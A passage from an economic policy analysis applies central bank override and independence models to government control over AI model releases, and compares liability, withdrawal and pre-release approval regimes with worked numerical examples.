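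Laws also differ from practice. The ECB chose to define price stability as inflation below 2% and to publish a monthly bulletin, although its statute required neither. Counting these choices would raise its total from 4 to 7. The Bank of England's 11 points come from a bill that Parliament had not yet passed, but the government and the Bank had agreed to act as if it had. The Federal Reserve gets a point because a simple majority in Congress can change its law, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority.

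De Haan and colleagues found no significant relationship between accountability and inflation in 1997. Each extra point on the accountability index was associated with 0.09 points more inflation, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test is weak because it covers only one year, when many European governments were holding inflation down to qualify for the euro. De Haan and colleagues didn't add more years because so many of the laws had recently changed.

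They also cite work by de Haan and Kooi, who split measures of central bank independence into parts and found that only the freedom to set interest rates was related to inflation in OECD countries. De Haan and colleagues infer that who bears final responsibility isn't crucial for inflation. But final responsibility is hard to separate from the freedom to set interest rates. A bank that the government can easily overrule isn't really free to set them, even if it is legally free to do so. The finding could equally mean that a formal right to override has little effect because it is hard to use.

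Whether the trade-off appears also depends on how independence is measured. Briault and colleagues built their own accountability index for 14 countries and found that more accountable central banks tended to be less independent. De Haan and colleagues point out that this relationship disappears when the same accountability scores are compared with two other indices of independence.

### Override clauses that nobody uses

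Several countries have written something like Lohmann's override into law. The best-known case is Canada. In 1961, its government wanted looser monetary policy than James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, would allow. The government had no legal right to instruct him, so it introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned. A 1967 law then gave the finance minister a formal way to settle such disagreements.

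| Country and law | What the government can do | What makes it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1967 | Give the governor a written directive on policy | The minister must consult the governor, get cabinet approval and publish the directive |
| Netherlands, 1948 (since replaced) | Instruct the bank on monetary policy | The minister answers to parliament for the policy |
| New Zealand, 1989 (since replaced) | Replace the objective of price stability for a limited period | The order is public, and the bank still chooses how to meet the new objective |
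| Australia, 1959 | Decide the policy if it can't agree with the bank | The treasurer must put both sides' arguments before parliament |
| United Kingdom, 1998 | Direct the bank in extreme economic circumstances | The order lapses unless Parliament soon approves it |

No government appears to have used any of these powers. De Haan and colleagues think this matters little in the Dutch case, because the possibility of an instruction influences the bank anyway. But in the model, overrides never happen whether the bank gives way to the government or ignores it, so an unused power may have a strong influence on the bank or none at all.

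Britain and Germany show how different a government's legal power over a central bank can be from its actual control. From 1946, British law allowed the Treasury to give the Bank of England directions. The Treasury never formally did so, yet the government controlled monetary policy, and Briault and colleagues wrote in 1996 that it still set both the targets and the instruments. The German government apparently never used its power to suspend the Bundesbank's decisions either, but the Bundesbank was one of the most independent central banks in the world. However, de Haan and colleagues mention the argument that the threat of a change in the law kept the Bundesbank broadly in line with what elected politicians wanted.

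To tell whether the clause acts as a threat or has no effect, one would need to know what the bank would have done without it. A researcher could compare a bank's decisions before and after its country adopts or repeals such a clause, or look for signs that ministers were pressing the bank in private.

Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, took the second approach with the Federal Reserve, which has no override clause. He used archives to count the meetings and calls between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Most contact isn't pressure, so he identified pressure in the data by using a well-documented case, in which Richard Nixon pushed the chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election. He found that political pressure raised prices strongly and for a long time, without raising output. It also affected people's expectations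 of inflation more than an ordinary loosening of policy did.

This is close to what the model predicts when a government gains influence over the bank, although Nixon had no legal right to overrule the Federal Reserve. A formal override might not have the same effect, because a government might use a public power more sparingly. Canada's directive is public and the minister has to defend it, while Nixon's pressure was mostly private. Drechsel's method also depends heavily on one president and one chairman, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect.

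### How much weight the theory can bear

The evidence moderately supports the claim that political control raises inflation in rich countries, but there is little support for the claim that it steadies output. The evidence hardly tests the narrower claim about making an override easier, because the governments with override powers haven't used them and the laws differ in too many other ways.

Another limitation of the theory is that it attributes high inflation only to temptation, when central banks also make mistakes. Lastra (2024), in *Mission creep, democratic accountability and central bank independence*, criticises their failure to see that the inflation that returned in 2021 would persist, and asks whether groupthink or faulty models were to blame. Making a bank harder to overrule wouldn't correct such an error. An override might, but only if the government understood the situation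 better than the bank.

Lastra doubts that the argument for independence extends even to central banks' other work. Economists developed it for monetary policy, where the danger is a politician who wants lower interest rates. Many central banks now also supervise commercial banks, and a supervisor needs protection from the firms it oversees as well as from ministers. She concludes that independence in supervision needs a new justification. Anyone who applies the model outside monetary policy would have to establish who faces a temptation, how strong it is and whether the government would respond better to shocks, because these can't be inferred from studies of inflation.

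## Does the central bank result hold for AI releases?

The central bank result holds for AI releases if developers are more cautious than the government. If the government is more cautious, both effects reverse, so an easier override makes people expect stricter releases and weakens the response to shocks. Which case applies can't be worked out from the mathematics.

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts wrote only about inflation. Extending their model to AI releases, as this section does, is new and has not had the scrutiny that economists have given the theory of central banking. Published comparisons between financial institutions and AI have addressed other questions. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses the Federal Reserve as a template for protecting safety teams from their own companies' chief executives. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*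 (Mehta, 2026) adapts Basel III, the rules that bank regulators adopted after the 2008 crisis, to models that developers use internally. Neither paper covers what people come to expect when a government can overrule a developer.

### The model in new terms

| Central bank model | AI releases | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Laxity: how permissive release decisions are, where zero is the best long-run level | L |
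| Expected inflation | Expected laxity | Lᵉ |
| Output | AI capability in use, where zero is the amount people have planned for | y |
| Output target | The gain government seeks from releases more permissive than expected | k |
| Central bank's extra weight on inflation | Developer's extra weight on safety | g |
| Shock to output | Unforeseen jump or shortfall in capability, with variance s | v |

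The developer takes the place of the central bank, and the cost of overriding keeps its meaning. Laxity can fall below zero, which means that developers hold back useful models for longer than they should. The main equation also keeps its form:

y = L − Lᵉ + v

Suppose the American government wants a lead over foreign rivals. If the rivals expect it to be permissive about releases, they will already have sped up their own, and the lead will widen only if the government is more permissive than they expected. The government would therefore like to sound strict beforehand and be permissive afterwards, much as a government facing high unemployment would like to promise low inflation and then allow more.

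If a new model turns out to be far better at breaking into computer networks than anyone foresaw, v is positive. Releasing it on the usual terms would make more hacking capability available than hospitals and banks have prepared for, so the terms should be stricter. If clumsy safeguards turn away legitimate researchers, v is negative and the terms should be more permissive.

The government's loss is ½L² + ½(y − k)². The developer's loss is ½(1 + g)L² + ½(y − k)², where g is positive if the developer is more cautious than the government and negative if it is laxer. As before, the government moves halfway to the level of laxity that would bring y to its target, and the developer moves 1/(2 + g) of the way.

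### Who is more cautious?

Over time, people's expectations become right on average. If the government decides, correct expectations require Lᵉ = ½(k + Lᵉ), so expected laxity is k. If the developer decides, expected laxity is k/(1 + g), which is half the government's level when g = 1 and twice that level when g = −0.5.

This comparison assumes that society wants what the government wants. On average y is zero because people anticipate the laxity, so missing the target adds ½k² to society's loss whoever decides. Laxity adds another ½k² under the government, 0.125k² under the cautious developer and 2k² under the lax one. The government offsets half of each shock, the cautious developer a third and the lax developer two-thirds. Shocks therefore add 0.25s under the government, which is the minimum, and 0.278s under either developer.

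| Who decides | Expected laxity | Share of a shock offset | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | k | 1/2 | k² + 0.25s |
| Cautious developer (g = 1) | 0.5k | 1/3 | 0.625k² + 0.278s |
| Lax developer (g = −0.5) | 2k | 2/3 | 2.5k² + 0.278s |

The government does better than the cautious developer only if s is greater than 13.5k², which means a typical shock must be about 3.7 times the gain the government seeks. This matches the central bank result. The threshold depends on how cautious the developer is. It is about 153k² for a developer only slightly stricter than the government (g = 0.1), because such a developer lowers expected laxity and responds to shocks almost as well as the government does. It falls towards 2k², but never below it, for an extremely strict developer, which hardly responds to shocks at all.

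The government does better than the lax developer, whatever the size of the shocks. Giving the government the final decision halves expected laxity and reduces the share of each shock that release policy offsets from two-thirds to a half. This weaker response is better because the lax developer changes its release policy too much after a shock.

That last point is probably the least believable part of the translation. It implies that a developer with little concern for safety would tighten its releases more than the government would after finding a dangerous capability, though from a more permissive starting point. The formula gives this result because such a developer cares little where L ends up and so moves it freely in both directions. A real company with little concern for safety might ignore the finding. If it ignored every shock, society's loss from them would be 0.5s instead of 0.278s,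 so correcting the assumption would strengthen the case for government.

Governments will rarely be able to override a developer without cost. Suppose k is 1, the developer is the lax party and shocks are small enough to ignore. Expected laxity is 2 if an override costs the government more than 0.25, because the developer can then do as it likes. It falls to 1.4 at a cost of 0.04 and to 1.2 at a cost of 0.01. In the central bank example, lowering the cost over the same range raised expected inflation.

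When the developer is more cautious than the government, the government usually wants more permissive releases. A power only to block can't bring those about, so expected laxity doesn't rise. The power matters only after a dangerous shock so large that both would hold models back and the government would hold them back further. The drawback that Eijffinger and Hoeberichts found therefore comes mostly from a government's ability to make a reluctant developer release something, perhaps through public contracts or threats. A law that grants only a power to block largely avoids this drawback.

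### Benefits that don't depend on surprise

In the central bank model, expected inflation does not raise output. The equivalent assumption for AI, that an expected release brings no benefit, is much harder to accept. A model that helps chemists find new drugs is still useful if everyone knew it was coming. A developer's lead over rivals may disappear if they anticipate the release, but most of the ordinary benefits won't.

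Suppose expectations cancel only half of the gain, so that y = L − ½Lᵉ + v. Expected laxity is then 0.67k under the government and 0.4k under the cautious developer. Without shocks, their losses are nearly equal, at 0.44k² and 0.40k². The government now does better if s is greater than 1.6k², compared with 13.5k² before. If expectations cancel less than about 28% of the gain, the government does better even without shocks, because the benefits lost through the developer's caution outweigh the reduction in harm from laxity.

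The central bank argument for leaving release decisions to a cautious developer is therefore weaker for AI than it appears from the original numbers, and how much weaker depends on why the government wants permissive releases. If it mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival who will respond, the original threshold may be roughly right, but if it wants better medicines and cheaper software, the threshold is too high. In either case, the lax developer still does worse than the government.

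### A government that prefers to refuse

So far k has been positive, but a government might instead want releases to be stricter than people expect. Officials may fear the blame for a visible disaster more than they value benefits that nobody will credit to them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives another reason: a central regulator would be a chokepoint where many interest groups could lobby to slow AI down. Members of a licensed profession, for example, might seek a rule requiring one of them to review any AI output that competes with their work.

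The same paper notes that regulators often know much less than the firms they oversee and find it hard not to defer to them, which would raise k again, so theory alone doesn't settle the sign. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook, July 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI thought recent American interventions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. That is some evidence that the government is stricter than the developers, although a company might make the same complaint about a justified refusal.

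Suppose the government and the developer want opposite things. Society wants no surprise in either direction, the government has a target of −1, and the developer has a target of 1. If the government decides, people come to expect laxity of −1. Useful models stay unavailable, companies plan accordingly, and society loses 0.5 + 0.25s. If the cautious developer decides, expected laxity is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125 + 0.278s, so the government does better only if s is above 13.5. If the lax developer decides, expected laxity is 2 and the loss is 2 + 0.278s, which is higher than under the government at any s. The lax developer could be the better choice only if the government's bias were more than twice the developer's.

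This comparison treats a release decision that is too strict as equally bad as one that is too permissive by the same amount. People who think a catastrophe is much worse than a delay will accept more bias towards refusal than these numbers would justify. But limiting the government to blocking releases doesn't protect against this bias, because a government with this bias wants to block them.

### Building on the flood plain

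A government can also become too permissive when it gains nothing from surprising people. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, people build houses on the plain because they expect the government to add dams later.

King (2006) turned the example into a small model in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone earns 100 and living on the plain is worth an extra 5. A dam costs each taxpayer 10, and without one, floods cut a resident's income to 70. If nobody lives on the plain, everyone has 100. If everyone lives there, each person has 95 with a dam and 75 without one, so the government builds it.

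If you expect the others to move to the plain, you are better off moving too, because the government will build the dam and tax you for it wherever you live, leaving you with 95 on the plain and 90 elsewhere. If you expect them to stay away, you are better off staying away too, because without the dam you would have 75 on the plain and 100 elsewhere. Both outcomes are stable, and people's expectations alone determine which occurs. King points out that before moving, people would vote unanimously for a ban on building, and after moving, they would vote unanimously for the dam.

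Expecting the government to be lax could make it lax in the same way. If investors think the government will permit the next generation of models, they pay for data centres, developers train the models, and customers redesign their work around them. A refusal would then waste this spending, which makes the government more likely to permit the models. If investors had expected refusals, they would have spent less, and refusing would have been easier. The same law could therefore lead to strict decisions in one country and lax ones in another, depending on what investors expect.

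Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop, will be worth $5 billion to its developer and customers, and will do $2 billion of harm to other people. Society loses $1 billion if the project goes ahead, so a government deciding at the start should refuse. But once the developer has spent the $4 billion, refusing won't recover it, and a release does $3 billion more good than harm, so the government should permit it. If the developer captures the whole $5 billion and pays for none of the harm, it can foresee the permission and make a profit of $1 billion.

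In King's model, a single dominant resident would stay off the flood plain, because that resident would both cause the dam to be built and pay for it. This reassuring result doesn't apply to AI releases. A dominant AI developer leads the government to permit release but leaves much of the harm to others, so it has a reason to spend early and visibly.

Political pressure may make refusal harder still. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race in which policymakers learn about a technology's harms while its industry gains the power to resist regulation. That power depends on how many jobs the industry supports, how much the public likes it, how much money it has and where its voters live. Callander mentions the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. In the model's terms, the cost of overriding rises over time, so the government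 may lose much of its control over releases just as it learns how to use that control.

The AI equivalent of a ban on building would be a decision made before anyone spends the money, perhaps when a developer plans a training run, but at that stage there is no finished model to test. A rigid rule can also hurt people who acted in good faith. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the hypothetical example of a river that seldom floods but sweeps away homes whose owners were not gambling on a rescue. They would get nothing under a strict rule against bailouts. A developer that invested in good faith and then met an unforeseeable shock could be in a similar position, but a government that made an exception for it would encourage others to expect one.

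### Decisions that are hard to measure or undo

A central bank can change interest rates by a quarter of a point and change them back a month later. Some release decisions are similar, since a developer can widen access in stages, strengthen filters or limit what customers may do. Publishing the weights is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so the developer can't concede just enough to avoid an override. Making an override easier may then have no effect until the government would rather override the developer than accept the harm from the release, at which point the developer gives way completely.

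Once a model's weights are public, neither the developer nor the government can offset any of a later shock, so the loss is 0.5s whoever had the last word. For such shocks, the comparison between them depends only on expected laxity. Under the original assumption about surprise, the cautious developer is always better than the government and the lax one always worse. The prospect of a better response to shocks is therefore a reason to give government the last word only if the model stays on the developer's computers or the shock arrives before publication.

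The quadratic loss also fits irreversible decisions poorly. A government that wrongly delays an AI system can usually correct the mistake the next year, although some patients or businesses will have lost out by then, but it can't take back dangerous weights once they are published. A government and a developer with identical values might therefore both be stricter about releasing weights than about API access, which the formal model can't represent with a single number for laxity.

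*The Three-Condition Anchor*, an unsigned blog post about industrial policy, argues that independent central banks work partly because everyone can judge them against an agreed measure of inflation. AI has no comparable measure. Mehta proposes estimating how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level among existing systems. A model with a compute figure of 100, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.4 would score 20. If a rival then released a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy would drop to 0.25 and its score to 10, although it would be no safer.

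A relative score may help a regulator decide which company to look at first, which is closer to what Mehta has in mind, but it can't serve as a fixed standard of laxity. Mehta also wants a public indicator of how fast capabilities are advancing. The responsible official would have to address it publicly but could decide how to respond. That would help outsiders judge the reasons for a decision, but they would still have trouble telling a lax decision from a sensible response to a shock.

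Workers and firms see inflation figures every month, but major AI releases are few and their risks are disputed. People may therefore be wrong for years about how lax a government will be, and during that time it could gain from being more permissive than it had promised. Reputation would restrain it less, because the public might not notice the broken promise. Svensson's remedy is to cancel the temptation by setting the central bank a slightly too strict target. Applying that remedy to AI releases would require a number that both sides accept.

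### Several developers, and none that government chose

A country has one central bank but may have several frontier developers, some more cautious than others. Suppose there is a cautious developer with g = 1 and a lax one with g = −0.5, people form separate expectations about each, and shocks are small. If each developer decides for itself, the average loss is 1.56k². If the government sets both developers' release policies, the loss is k². If the government can only block releases, it restrains the lax developer but leaves the cautious one alone, and the average loss is 0.81k².

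Competition may also reduce each developer's caution. Qi's preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, starts from the observation that a model improves with more development time but a company gains by releasing before its rivals. A company might prefer to wait if its rivals also waited, but release early because it can't rely on them to do so. An override that applied to all of them could then bring each closer to the release timing it would have preferred.

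*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar result in a model of two firms that invest in safety and share the profits. Both firms can prefer a legal minimum slightly above what they would choose without regulation, because it also binds the other firm. But a weak requirement can lead the maker of the general-purpose AI model to invest less, making safety lower than it would be without regulation. Giving government the final decision on releases could have a similar effect if its standards are low and developers rely on its approval instead of their own caution. The central bank model excludes this possibility because it fixes the bank's preferences in advance.

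An override also works only on companies that the government can control. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once weights are published, a supervisor has no company to oversee, and that an agreement among the leading laboratories doesn't bind the developers of open models. Foreign competition can also change the government's aims. Eastland and Cook reported that American officials hurried to give the industry more clarity after the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. If such news raises k, the government becomes more permissive just when it has less control over what is available worldwide.

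The last difference is that government did not choose the developer. In Rogoff's argument, society deliberately makes g positive by appointing a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is. A developer's caution depends on its founders, owners and staff. Caputo found in 2024 that OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its internal safety advisory group, who served one-year terms and had no listed protection against removal. The board, which was meant to check the chief executive, relied on that group for information. Caputo suggests having the board ratify appointments, protecting members from dismissal and giving the group its own funds. Reforms like these could raise g without giving government the final decision, but a company could later reverse them unless the law prevented it.

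A government could appoint its own cautious decision-maker by setting up an independent agency, but this may not be possible in the United States. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favours such an agency in principle but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to make one independent, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve.

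A developer's stated concern for safety isn't enough to show which case applies, because the developer also has its own reasons to release a model. Suppose it gives safety twice the government's weight (g = 1) but has three times as much to gain from permissive releases. Expected laxity is then 1.5k, compared with k under the government, and the developer still offsets only a third of each shock. Society's loss is 1.63k² + 0.278s, so the government does better whatever the size of the shocks. Whether a developer is cautious in the relevant sense has to be judged from what it released, what it held back and how much money it gave up by waiting.

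## When do economic models favour state approval over liability or later withdrawal?

A developer's caution depends partly on what a bad release would cost it. The central bank model leaves this out because central banks are not sued over inflation. Economists who study dangerous products usually compare three arrangements. Under liability, the firm decides whether to release the product and pays for any harm. Under withdrawal, the firm makes that decision, but government can later order the product off the market. Under approval, the firm cannot sell the product until government agrees.

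### Harm that a company can't pay for

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors for choosing between suing firms after harm occurs and regulating their safety: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

If a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, whatever a court awards, so its expected loss is only $200 million. If extra testing costs $300 million and halves the risk, it saves society $500 million in expected harm but saves the developer only $100 million, so the developer skips the tests. Higher damages wouldn't change this, because the developer already couldn't pay the full amount. The tests would pay for themselves only if the developer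 had at least $60 billion in assets.

Victims may also fail to sue. A hospital that loses its computers to hackers may never find out which model the hackers used. If only one victim in four wins compensation, courts could in principle multiply damages by four. A developer could then pay the $8 billion it owed for $2 billion of harm, but not the $40 billion it owed for $10 billion of harm. A template state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would allow joint liability among the companies in a frontier model's value chain, so that victims could collect from whichever of them has money. This helps unless the harm exceeds their combined assets.

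Regulation fails when the authority cannot tell dangerous models from safer ones. Suppose a second model carries a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, and only the developers know which is which. Requiring the tests for both costs $600 million and prevents $550 million of expected harm, a net loss of $50 million. With ten models that the authority cannot tell apart, the requirement is worthwhile only if at least six carry the 1% risk. Liability would work better here if the developers were rich enough to pay for any harm they caused, because each would test only if testing prevented more expected harm than it cost.

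Neither liability nor regulation is therefore always better. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that using both is generally better than using one. A legal minimum restrains firms that couldn't pay damages, and the threat of a lawsuit encourages firms to do more than the minimum if they know their product is unusually risky. In the 1983 working paper behind the main article, he also concluded that the typical features of heavily regulated activities, especially serious hazards to health or the environment, justify direct controls.

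Shavell's argument supports regulation, but that could mean a testing requirement with fines. Giving government the final decision on each release also requires a reason why a general rule wouldn't be enough. In the later models, that reason depends on when people learn about the danger.

### Learning before and after release

Some dangers show up in tests and others only in use. Suppose that over five years a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a month if it is safe, or do $3 billion of harm a month if it is dangerous. If nobody can withdraw it, releasing it is worthwhile only if it is at least 75% likely to be safe. If a month of use would reveal the danger and government could then withdraw the model, releasing it would be worthwhile even if it were only 5% likely to be safe.

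Testing before release may be better still. If a month of laboratory tests would reveal as much as a month of use, and the tests cost little, testing first is better whenever the chance that the model is safe is below 75%. But if the tests would take six months to reveal the same thing, releasing first is better once that chance exceeds a third. The case for a review before release therefore depends on how quickly tests reveal dangers compared with ordinary use, and on whether anyone can undo the release.

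*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) develops a fuller model of this choice, in which nobody knows whether a product is good or bad. Before release, the firm pays for tests, and everyone sees the results. After release, evidence arrives without further spending, but a bad product does harm. The ideal policy sets three levels of confidence that the product is good: a low one at which the firm should give up, a high one at which it should release, and one in between at which it should withdraw a product already on sale.

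The firm earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release at once and never withdraw. Making the firm pay for all the harm solves the problem completely if the firm also receives all the benefits of a good product. If other people receive some of the benefits, full liability makes the firm give up too early, release too late and withdraw too soon, so courts should charge it less than the full harm.

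A power to order withdrawal gives a firm a reason to test even if no law requires it, because a product released on weak evidence may soon have to be withdrawn. Henry and colleagues compared this power with liability set so that the firm would withdraw the product at the same point. The firm keeps more of its profit under the withdrawal power, so it keeps testing for longer after bad results. When testing is cheap, it also releases on weaker evidence than it would under liability.

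In their model, approval beats liability when a good product brings large benefits to people other than the firm. These benefits, rather than danger, are the reason for approval because the model assumes the firm can always pay damages. If the firm's assets were limited, as Shavell assumes, liability would lose much of its advantage even for products whose benefits go mostly to the firm.

When those outside benefits are very large, Henry and colleagues would also shield the firm from lawsuits and accept weaker evidence than would otherwise be ideal, so that the firm doesn't abandon testing too soon. For the same reason, the regulator promises to leave the product on sale after bad news for longer than it will want to once the news arrives. This is Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency again, and a firm that doubts the promise will invest less in testing.

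*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should make a related promise, never to reopen its decision. In the paper's model, people learn an activity's effects on others only after it begins, when undoing it is costly. Such a promise may be believable for a merger, but it is hard to imagine a government keeping it after discovering that a released model can help someone make a biological weapon.

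### How a veto makes firms produce evidence

An approval regime moves the burden of proof to the developer. If an authority thinks a model is 60% likely to be safe and requires 95% for approval, the developer has to provide the missing evidence. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous one passes half the time, independently each time. Each pass then doubles the odds that the model is safe. Three passes raise the probability to 92% and a fourth raises it to 96%, so the developer needs four. A dangerous model has a one in 16 chance of passing all four.

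This works only if the authority sees failed tests as well as passes. A developer that privately ran 16 sets of four tests and submitted the best set would have a 64% chance of getting four passes for a dangerous model. Henry and colleagues assume that all results are public, which they defend for medicines on the grounds that drug companies must disclose clinical trial results. An AI approval regime would need a similar rule, for instance one requiring developers to register tests before running them.

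Drug regulation gives some idea of how much evidence companies will produce when the state can veto a product. Henry and colleagues report that the average drug takes 12 years from pre-clinical testing to approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared with three to seven years for medical devices. These figures include the companies' own research and trials, so they don't measure how long officials take to decide. They also don't show how much testing the companies would have done without a veto. But few firms would spend years on trials before selling a drug if they were allowed to sell it first.

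A formal veto can also be much weaker than it appears. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new aircraft before anyone can sell it, but it has long delegated parts of this work to manufacturers. Henry and colleagues quote a 2015 audit which found that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate 394 days after its first flight, and two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, though the timing doesn't prove that delegation caused the crashes. A government can therefore keep final responsibility in law while the firm makes most of the judgements behind the decision.

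Approval needn't replace liability either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug and its label doesn't protect the manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it had held that approval does protect manufacturers of medical devices. Evidence on whether lawsuits discourage useful products is mixed. Henry and colleagues cite research by Galasso and Luo, who found that greater liability risk for medical implants reduced innovation further up the supply chain, though some earlier studies had different results. Henry and colleagues also cite evidence that lawsuits drove several vaccines off the market in the 1980s and 1990s.

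The FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for frontier models. A device that reads X-rays has a stated purpose, so the agency can check whether it does that one job safely. It is harder to define a passing result for a general-purpose model, which has no such limit. *Certified Safe*, which draws partly on earlier work by Carpenter and Ezell on an "FDA for AI", recommends seriously considering an approval regime but calls for several preparatory steps first.

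### The regulator's two kinds of error

An authority can approve a harmful product or refuse a useful one. The victims of a harmful drug are identifiable, and their families can testify before Congress. But patients usually never learn that a drug the authority refused would have helped them recover.

This difference can lead even an honest official to refuse too often. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be safe, and would bring $10 billion in benefits if it is safe but do $30 billion of harm if it isn't. Approving it is worth $6 billion on average. If the official gets all the blame for the harm but credit for only a quarter of the benefits, approval looks to him like an expected loss of $0.75 billion, so he refuses.

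*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) studies a regulator who can't put reliable probabilities on the outcomes and knows that others will judge her decision in hindsight. She tries to minimise her worst possible regret. In the same example, full approval risks a regret of $30 billion and refusal risks one of $10 billion. If benefits and harm both grow in proportion to the number of users, giving only a quarter of them access limits her regret to $7.5 billion either way. Malladi found that such a regulator limits or delays approval even when she isn't waiting for new information, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from sensible caution.

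But officials can also be punished for delay. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and the public could see the harm done by each week without a vaccine. Henry and colleagues describe the pressure on American and European regulators to approve vaccines faster. In the example above, the official approves once he gets credit for more than a third of the benefits. Patients' groups, companies and elected politicians can all raise that share by complaining about delays.

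Regulators' bias towards refusal may be weaker for AI than for medicines. Frontier developers are rich and well connected. If the government blocks a model, the developer's customers can also see what a rival's similar model does for them, whereas patients waiting for an unknown drug have no such comparison. But a single attack traced to an approved model could make officials far more cautious for years. It is hard to know in advance which way an AI authority would lean, and the two pressures may not balance.

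### A slow rollout when danger becomes clear with time

A government can allow a technology in some sectors and not others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch one by one to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

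As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. In one model's example, the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. The best plan starts with the least dangerous sectors and takes about 40 years to reach the whole economy if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, or almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

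In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should be adopted more slowly if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. Faster growth makes a later disaster more damaging. It also shifts more of the technology's value into the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster.

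Firms in this model adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. A tax specific to each sector could correct this, but it might have to be very large. If the damage in a sector would be four times its output and firms would bear half of it, the initial tax would need to be about 71% of output, given the slower growth rate and the model's other figures. With the faster growth rate, it would need to be five times output, which is effectively a ban.

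Where government can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose whether to adopt a new technology and barring it from high-risk sectors until a set date. A government could apply a similar rule to a model that stays on its developer's computers, for example by permitting its use in customer service before permitting it in power stations. It couldn't enforce such limits in the same way on an open-weight model.

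The long delays depend heavily on the model's assumption that the danger becomes clear as time passes, however few people use the technology. If people discover harms mainly by using it, they learn much less by waiting. The speed of learning also matters. If a disaster would take two years on average to appear instead of 20, confidence would grow ten times as fast, though the danger in the first years would also be greater. The example therefore supports a gradual rollout more than any particular length of delay.

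### When developers are too optimistic

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes the most direct case for approval. It considers a developer that sincerely believes its model is less dangerous than the rest of society thinks. Liability then fails even if the developer can pay for all the harm. If the possible harm is again $100 billion, and society puts the risk at 1% but the developer puts it at 0.1%, the developer expects to pay $100 million in damages. It will go ahead with a release that would earn it $500 million, even though society expects to lose $1 billion.

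Government could stop the release by charging the developer the expected $1 billion beforehand. But this doesn't work well for a limited trial, which the paper calls a beta test. A trial exposes some people to harm but may reveal whether a wider release is safe. The optimistic developer overestimates the chance that the trial will lead to a profitable release, so it wants to include too many people. The right tax would depend on exactly how optimistic the developer is, and the developer would claim to be pessimistic if that lowered its tax.

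The proposed solution has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise it limits the number of people in a trial, reviews the results, and then either permits a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI model. In the economic model, this produces the best possible outcome, and the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes.

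The best size for the trial depends on the value of what it may reveal compared with the expected net harm of adding another user. The formula is

trial size = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

Here N is the number of potential users, κ is the smallest trial that is certain to be informative, Λ is the ratio of benefit to cost, and α sets how quickly the chance of learning something rises with the size of the trial. With 100 million potential users, κ at 10 million, α at 0.5 and Λ at 0.1, the best trial for society has 2.5 million users and a 50% chance of revealing anything. A larger trial would be more likely to be informative but would expose too many people. A developer who was optimistic enough to think the ratio was twice as high would choose 10 million users.

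Guerreiro and colleagues treat Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a trial that a developer chose to run itself. They also describe a 2025 economic model by Koh and Sanguanmoo. When a regulator is unsure how firms learn, that model supports limits that change as evidence arrives.

If nobody can reverse a release, a trial of this kind has no value in the model, and the regulator should permit the release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. In practice, a developer can still run a trial by hosting the model on its own computers before publishing the weights. That trial would show how ordinary customers misuse the model, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards, so it is a weaker guide to an open-weight release.

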